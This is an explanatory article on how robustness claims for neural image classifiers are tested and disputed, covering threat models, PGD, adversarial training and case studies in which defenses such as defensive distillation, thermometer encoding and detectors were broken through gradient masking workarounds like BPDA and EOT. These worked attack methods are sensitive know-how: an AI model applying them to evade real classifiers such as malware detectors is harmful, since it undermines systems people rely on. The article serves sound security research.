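# How adversarial robustness claims for neural networks are evaluated and contested

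## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from labeled examples. Many groups have proposed defenses, which are training methods, added components or procedures meant to make a network robust, and each proposal includes a figure for how well the defended network withstands attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that other researchers soon find the evaluations of most proposed defenses to be incorrect or incomplete. The US standards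 agency NIST (2025) likewise reports that researchers publish defenses after testing them against fairly weak adversaries, and stronger attacks then break the defenses.

The problem is older than deep learning, with attacks on spam filters dating from 2004. Its modern form dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that the eye can hardly tell, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled all the altered pictures they printed as ostriches. On images of handwritten digits, changes designed to fool the network, averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), made one small network wrong every time, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. A test with random noise therefore reveals very little about what an adversary can do, so a robustness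 claim has to concern the worst input within some stated range.

### The threat model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong answer. A threat model sets those limits by describing the adversary that a defense should withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide this description into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on a threat model because a robustness claim without one is hard to test, since either no experiment can contradict it or a trivial experiment can.

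Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning the adversary will accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants one particular wrong answer. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

The adversary's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model and its weights, to black-box, where they can only send queries and read the answers. Assuming white-box access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should never rely on keeping a system's workings secret. The defender may still hold a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot extract it. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse does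 not hold.

Researchers limit the adversary's capability by setting a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). This is the largest change the adversary may make, measured by some distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. Without a limit, the adversary could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer.

Most image work measures that change with an Lp norm, a family of distances of which three are in wide use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change. Take a three-pixel image with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and two altered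 versions of it:

| Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50, 0.90) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.40, 0.70, 0.70) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

An L2 budget of 0.32 allows the version in the top row but not the other, while an L∞ budget of 0.25 does the opposite. A claim such as "robust at ε = 0.3" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

Carlini and Wagner concede that no Lp distance matches human perception perfectly. Researchers still use these distances because they are precise and because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic adversaries.

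Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. MNIST consists of grayscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. The usual L∞ budget there is 0.3, so a black pixel can go almost a third of the way to white, and people can often still read the digit. Whether results on MNIST mean much for harder tasks is disputed. CIFAR-10 consists of small color photographs in ten classes, and the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each color channel. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, took that budget and an L2 budget of 0.5 from earlier work, which had chosen both so that the true label should stay the same. The two budgets describe quite different adversaries, since changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times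 the L2 budget.

### The worst case, and why nobody can compute it

Once the threat model is fixed, robustness becomes a number. Let f be the model, y the correct label, D the distance and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. (The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y.) The worst-case loss within the budget is

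average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Inside the brackets, the adversary picks the most damaging permitted version of each input, and the result is then averaged over the data. Papers more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Its true value is the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Making no change is also permitted, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

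The maximum is hard to find because, unlike an average, it can't be estimated from a few hundred samples. On a single MNIST image, an adversary who either leaves each pixel alone or moves it by exactly 0.3 already has 2⁷⁸⁴ options, roughly 10²³⁶. Random trials can cover only a tiny fraction of these. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault. Croce and colleagues also point out that computing exact robust accuracy under an Lp budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the running time of every known exact method can increase very steeply as the network grows.

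### Projected gradient descent

Evaluators therefore search for the maximum. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Under an L∞ budget the attack runs like this:

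1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the edge of the range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

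As a formula, with t counting the steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

(The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Suppose a three-pixel image is x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.95), with perturbation limit ε = 0.10 and step size α = 0.04. The permitted ranges are 0.10 to 0.30, 0.40 to 0.60, and 0.85 to 1.00; the last stops at 1.00 because no pixel can exceed 1. If the random start is (0.28, 0.45, 0.97) and the gradient there is (2.1, −0.3, 0.7), the signs are +1, −1 and +1, so the step leads to (0.32, 0.41, 1.01). Projection lowers the first pixel to 0.30 and the last to 1.00, giving (0.30, 0.41, 1.00) as the next point. To a first approximation, the loss has risen by 0.02 × 2.1 + 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.075.

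Under L∞, the attack step can use the sign of the gradient and discard its size because each pixel can change by up to ε, however much the others change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the step for any Lp norm as the direction of steepest ascent under that norm. For L2, this is the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to that length.

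### Adversarial training

The same search can train a network. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, but finding each one took an expensive optimization. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made the search cheap in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the whole budget in one step. At large budgets, networks trained on such examples learned to resist that one attack and showed no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues put PGD in its place and wrote the whole task as a min-max problem:

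min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] }

θ is the network's weights, δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of training images, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The group used 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. NIST lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defense that have proved resilient.

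### What a failed attack shows

Any such result depends on how thoroughly the attack searches, as the tables that Mądry and colleagues published also show. They attacked one trained MNIST network repeatedly at the same budget. Its accuracy was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps from a single random start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Their CIFAR-10 network, also unchanged between tests, was 56.1% accurate under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

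A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, because anyone can measure the change to the image and confirm that the model gets it wrong. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed one. The search can miss one because it used too few steps or a badly chosen step size. It can also miss one because the defense makes the model's gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking.

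So accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only bring it down. A lower bound has to come from proof. If a proof establishes that no permitted perturbation changes the model's correct answer on an image, that image counts as certified, and

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give both bounds on the robust accuracy of one MNIST network. Its designers had reported 96.38%. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks the paper introduced, lowered that to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees 93.32%. The status of 64 of the 10,000 test images is therefore unknown. Such a narrow gap is unusual. Croce and colleagues warn that certified figures are often well below the true value, especially when the designers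 did not train the network with the proof in mind.

### Scoring image by image

Evaluators usually run several attacks and can make mistakes when combining the results. An adversary may choose a different attack for each image, so an image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose that of 100 images, attack A leaves 60 correctly classified and attack B leaves 55. If 15 images fall only to A, 20 only to B, and 25 to both, then 40 survive both attacks. The figure to report is 40%, not the 55% left by the stronger attack. The totals for A and B are not enough to calculate this figure, since they are compatible with anything from 15 to 55 survivors.

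In Carlini and colleagues' formula for this rule, an image scores 1 for an attack if the model is still right after it, and 0 if the model is wrong. The correct figure is the average of each image's lowest score across all attacks. Averaging each attack's scores over all images first, and then taking the lowest average, gives the 55% instead.

The choice of attacks can affect measured robustness far more than the method of combining their results. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 defense with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Scored separately, the attacks left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. Accuracy was 18.50% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks. The network's clean accuracy was also 79.28%, so an evaluator who ran only the third attack would have measured no loss of accuracy.

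### Where opinions divide

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at the 8/255 budget. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, and the average was 53.44%. The model with the highest score classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network. Like every figure that comes from attacks, the 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

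Researchers disagree about what would establish a robustness claim. Tramèr and colleagues hold that someone has to study each defense and design an attack against it, because no automatic procedure can replace that work. Croce and Hein want every new defense to be tested against at least a standard set of attacks with no settings to tune, so that outsiders can compare claims. Others are stricter and accept only a mathematical proof, because even the best attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Still other critics argue that tests with small Lp perturbations measure the wrong thing and that robustness needs a different test altogether.

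## Gradient masking and the attacks that get around it

If the gradient of the loss is zero, the sign step in PGD changes no pixels, so the attack ends at its starting point even when adversarial examples lie within the budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that stop attacks in this way. One of its examples is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples and so has no useful gradient. An attacker can build a smooth approximation of the classifier and find adversarial examples for the approximation, which often fool the original too.

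### Defensive distillation

Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed a defense that turned out to mask gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, modified the softmax, the last layer of a classifier. The layers before it produce one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

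probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
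4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The group reasoned that attackers exploit large gradients, so a smoother network with smaller gradients should be harder to fool. They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, up to 112 pixels per image, and made 900 attempts on each network. At a distillation temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on clean accuracy. Gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the group took as evidence for the defense. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported the same pattern with the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 dropped from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

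Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, argued that the small gradients were an artifact of large logits. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. At test time the logits are still large but are no longer divided. On average, their absolute values summed to 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

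The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. In a two-class example with logits of 5 (correct) and 0 (wrong), the wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, so the derivatives are −0.0067 and 0.0067, which are small but usable. With logits of 500 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero, and both derivatives become zero. The gradient at each pixel is a sum of terms that each contain one of these derivatives as a factor, so it is also zero.

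An attacker can divide all the logits by 100 before computing the gradient without changing the network's answer on any image, because the largest logit stays the largest. With this and two smaller changes to the original attack, Carlini and Wagner made a distilled MNIST network give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, altering 45 pixels on average. They admit that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they made the changes with distilled networks in mind, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

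### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner left the softmax out of the attack altogether and worked on the logits. To make the model answer with a target class t, their L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

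Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term of the objective keeps the change small. In the second term, f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f reaches zero once the two are equal, and a larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ. If the highest other logit is 500 and the target's is 480, f is 20. Its gradient is the gradient of the highest other logit minus the gradient of the target's, and large logits do not make this difference vanish.

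The constant c balances the two terms. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces an adversarial example. To keep pixels in range, it writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w.

Using logits helped even against undefended networks. On an ordinary MNIST network with randomly chosen targets, the attack succeeded on 44% of images when f used probabilities and on all of them when the same formula used logits.

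The attack also succeeded on every image against distilled networks, as did its L0 and L∞ variants. The average L2 change it needed for a random target was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That slightly understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the required change nearly doubled, but the protection was still far from the near-immunity first reported. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the average change needed on MNIST. Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method effective, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

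An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the distilled network's answers and ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried, although the same method failed when they ran it on the distilled network itself. Carlini and Wagner got a similar result by raising κ, the margin by which an ordinary network had to misclassify their images. At κ = 40, the images always fooled the distilled network too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that needs only the model's final answers and also defeats distillation.

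The defense's designers accepted this conclusion in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017), writing that attackers could now evade the defense and that it "destroys gradients" which attacks rely on without reducing the model's error. They proposed a variant in which the second network learns an extra "outlier" class for inputs on which the first network is uncertain. On MNIST, attacks that used the new network's gradients did about as well as attacks transferred from other networks, which they took as a sign that the variant masked gradients less. They called their evaluation preliminary, and one of their three attacks still succeeded at some settings.

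### Three ways to lose the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found faults similar to distillation's numerical fault in a group of new defenses. They called the phenomenon obfuscated gradients and divided it into three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative, or because its arithmetic is unstable. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break up the nearly linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The paper reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known, up from 50.00%.

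Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use randomness. Xie and colleagues (2018) defended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by enlarging each input to a random size and randomly padding it with zeros. The attacker doesn't know which size and padding the classifier will use, and a gradient computed for one combination may point the wrong way for another.

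Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs many rounds of computation before it classifies. The gradient through all the rounds is a product of many factors, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, while fifty factors of 2 multiply to about 10¹⁵. PixelDefend (Song and colleagues, 2018) is one such defense. It uses a model of natural images to rewrite the input, pixel by pixel, into a nearby, more probable image. Its designers dismissed attacks on the complete system, arguing that the gradients would vanish and the attacks would take too much computation.

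### BPDA, worked on a defense that rounds pixels

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. To compute a gradient, software runs the input through the network to get the output (the forward pass), then multiplies derivatives together from the output back to the input (the backward pass). BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, replaces the component that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

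Many defenses put a component g in front of an ordinary classifier f, where g cleans up the image and returns something close to what it received. The simplest replacement for g is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1. At a point x̂, this gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so the classifier receives the two-pixel image x = (0.42, 0.68) as u = (0.4, 0.7). The classifier is correct whenever the score 2u₁ − u₂ is positive, and here the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. To push the score below zero, the attacker uses the loss L = u₂ − 2u₁, whose derivatives are −2 with respect to u₁ and 1 with respect to u₂.

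The chain rule multiplies each of these by the derivative of the rounding step. If the first pixel goes from 0.42 to 0.421, it still rounds to 0.4, so that derivative is zero:

true gradient = (−2 × 0, 1 × 0) = (0, 0)

PGD cannot move from this point, whatever its step size. BPDA replaces the zeros with the derivative of the identity:

BPDA gradient = (−2 × 1, 1 × 1) = (−2, 1)

The attack now darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With a budget of ε = 0.10 and steps of 0.04, it runs as follows:

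| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.42, 0.68) | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.72) | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.76) | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.2 |

The first step does not change the classifier's input. The second moves both pixels past a rounding threshold, and the classifier gives the wrong answer after a change of only 0.08 per pixel.

Athalye and colleagues used this identity replacement against JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of brightness levels, and PixelDefend. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. They often had to keep the real component on the forward pass. When they used the smooth replacement on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

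### Averaging over randomness

For random defenses the study used expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that Athalye and other colleagues had published in 2017. Let t be a random transformation drawn from a distribution T. The attacker aims at the average output over all draws, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

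In practice the attacker draws k transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. Suppose three draws give derivatives of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 for some pixel. The average is 0.2, so the attack should brighten the pixel. An attack that used only the second draw would darken it.

An attacker using EOT needs to know the distribution of the classifier's randomness, but not the particular draw it will make. Xie and colleagues had tested their random resizing defense against an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, and accuracy under that attack was 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong all ten times they ran it.

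A change of variables sometimes gets around the third kind of masking. Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues, 2018) replaces each input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among the generator's images, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. They found some, but the real defense finds the closest image only approximately, and its small errors made the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which reduced the defense's accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

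### Nine defenses from one conference

The defenses in the study came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to slides from a talk by Athalye and colleagues, the conference accepted 13 papers on defenses, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The study tested each of the nine under the threat model its designers had chosen. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to roughly zero and partly reduced the accuracy of the seventh, Defense-GAN. The table gives some of the results, with a budget of 0.031 in L∞ (about 8/255) for all defenses except the image transformations, which have an L2 budget.

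| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the study's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 79% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

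The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and could not substantially weaken any of that group's claims. Na and colleagues claimed much less for their defense. They had run a strong attack on it themselves and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where the Mądry network kept over 70%.

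Gradient masking can do harm during training as well as testing. Adversarial training alone did better than adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoding had weakened the attack used to train the combined network, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Objections and one correction

Guo and colleagues, who had proposed rebuilding each image from small patches of clean images, among other transformations, disputed the study's findings. They told Athalye and colleagues that the patching might be stronger against an adversary who doesn't know exactly how it works. Athalye and colleagues recorded the point in a footnote, but they generally argue that any convincing threat model must grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. The objection could support a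 narrower claim about less informed attackers, but it doesn't restore the original figure.

Ma and colleagues objected that they had never meant their method as a defense. The method measures how an input's distances to its neighbors are distributed, and they had offered it as a way to study adversarial examples. But they had also argued that it detects such examples and is hard to evade, and the critics tested that argument. Adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence passed the detector 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unaltered images, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

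Another objection was that some defenses have several parts, and the critics had broken each part separately. Athalye and colleagues conceded this in their talk, but replied that a combination of weak defenses is usually weak too, unless there is some argument that the parts make up for one another's weaknesses. This reply puts the burden of proof on the designers, but it is not a test of the combinations.

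The most serious challenge concerned an error by the critics. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off neurons in each layer and is more likely to keep those with large values. The 2018 study reported that averaging gradients over ten random draws cut SAP's accuracy to 0%. Two years later Dhillon, one of SAP's designers, and Carlini, one of its critics, withdrew that result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). SAP averages its output over many random runs, and Carlini had left this step out when he rebuilt the defense. To get the right accuracy on clean inputs without it, he had to sample twice as many neurons per layer as the original paper prescribed, which weakened the defense. Against a correct version, the 2018 attack mostly failed, with a targeted success rate below 50% even after 10,000 steps.

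Adversarial examples made on the same network without SAP did better, at 70%, which suggested that SAP was still masking gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random switching on the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, as in BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original verdict on SAP was right, but the evidence for it had been wrong for two years. The error was found only because both groups had published their code. Dhillon and Carlini also warn against treating BPDA as a cure-all, because it uses an incorrect gradient and often weakens an attack when used carelessly.

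These defenses are old, but masking still appears in papers from the 2020s. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that networks that read marked ballots had zero gradients because their outputs had saturated and 32-bit arithmetic rounded what remained of the gradients to zero, much as in distillation. *Keep It Real* (2025) attributes the apparent robustness of one image-compression defense to masking, because an attack did about as well when random noise replaced the defense's gradient. The zero derivative of rounding also reappears in networks that store their weights at low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the resulting resistance to gradient attacks gives a false sense of security.

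## The view that every defense needs an attack designed against it

Different attacks defeated thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend, and someone had to study how each defense worked before building the attack. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel, Aleksander Mądry and others think this is true of defenses in general. In their view, a robustness claim is credible only after a capable person has studied the defense and tried hard to defeat it.

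A robustness claim covers every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. They argue that designers have to look for the attack most likely to succeed, as if facing an "infinitely thorough" adversary with unlimited time to find it. Collecting attacks that fail isn't enough, because the list of possible attacks has no end.

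Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a cipher to explain why known attacks are no substitute for one designed against the defense. If a cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, anyone can break it by moving the letters back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack produces gibberish, but the new cipher is no safer. Carlini also pointed out that the defenses in well over half of the 200 or more papers then online already stopped existing attacks, so another defense that did the same was no advance.

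Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that prevents it. For example, rounding the pixels is enough to stop plain PGD.

### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense after that defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The order matters because changing the defense in response to an attack creates a new defense, and the search for an attack has to start again.

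An attack designed to break one defense is no longer adaptive when someone reuses it on another. BPDA with the identity function, for example, gives poor gradients for a component that changes its input a lot. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have tuned the step sizes and other default settings of existing attacks only on existing defenses, so those settings may be wrong for a new one.

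Tramèr and colleagues say such reuse is common. *Keep It Real* mentions a group that tested its improved defense only against the attack that had broken the previous version. Evaluators may still use known techniques if they have worked out why those techniques should defeat the defense they are testing.

### Ten detectors

An early demonstration concerned detectors, which try to recognize and reject adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten schemes in the first seven papers to propose detectors. They tested each scheme against an adversary who doesn't know about the detector and one who knows everything about it. Where those results were inconclusive, they added an adversary who knows how the designers trained the detector but doesn't know its weights.

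Grosse and colleagues trained a network to assign adversarial examples to an extra class. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made on an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the network with the extra class, it succeeded on every image, with an average L2 change of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the ordinary network.

Gong and colleagues used a separate detector network, so an attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with one additional class, "adversarial", whose score is

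(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z_F(x)ᵢ

Z_F(x)ᵢ is the classifier's logit for class i, and Z_D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive for images it classifies as adversarial. If the highest logit is 20 and the detector's output is 0.3, the extra class scores 26, so the merged classifier labels the image adversarial. If the detector's output is −0.3, the extra class scores 14, and the merged classifier gives the same label as the original classifier. An attack that makes the merged classifier output an ordinary but wrong class therefore fools both networks, and the standard Carlini and Wagner attack did so on every image.

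They chose this formula because its value does not swing by orders of magnitude, and such swings would have made the search fail. They found that more obvious formulas often made a detector look much more robust than it was. Against an adversary with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Thirteen defenses

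Designers then began to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To test whether newer defenses were robust, they chose thirteen from papers accepted at major machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They reported on every defense they chose, so they did not leave out any that survived. But the sample was not random, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the field. "Nearly all" overstates the share in this sample, since they report that three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive evaluation.

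All thirteen defenses were less robust than claimed, and the attacks used only techniques already in the literature. The table gives some results on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

| Defense | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes (many networks, each answering a yes-or-no question) | 57% | under 5% |
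| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to differ), ε = 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (averages answers over blends with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image), with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | 55% | 37% |

The last three defenses kept a fair amount of accuracy under attack, but adversarial training can explain that. The network used in mixup inference reached 42.5% accuracy without the defense, and ME-Net and the class detectors both did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

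Some errors in the original evaluations were mundane. The diverse ensemble had been tested with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back toward the original, cut it to 0%.

### Losses, weak parts and borrowed features

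Other failures came from the loss function that the attack maximized. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that the model still classifies correctly.

The class detectors of Yin and colleagues show how an attack can increase its loss without causing a misclassification. Each detector scores how well an image fits its class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximized a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 1, an attack that raises both by 5 increases the loss from 1 to 6, but the classifier still picks the true class, which now scores 9.

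Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class and maximized its lead over all the others. Once that class was ahead, they raised its score further to avoid rejection. They repeated this for each wrong class and kept the best result. They had expected this defense to survive, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

A complicated defense may also depend on one weak part. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues ran three networks on random samples and combined four terms into a score for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of these, a cross-entropy term, differed much between right and wrong classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to under 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The other terms had made the defense hard to optimize against without adding much protection.

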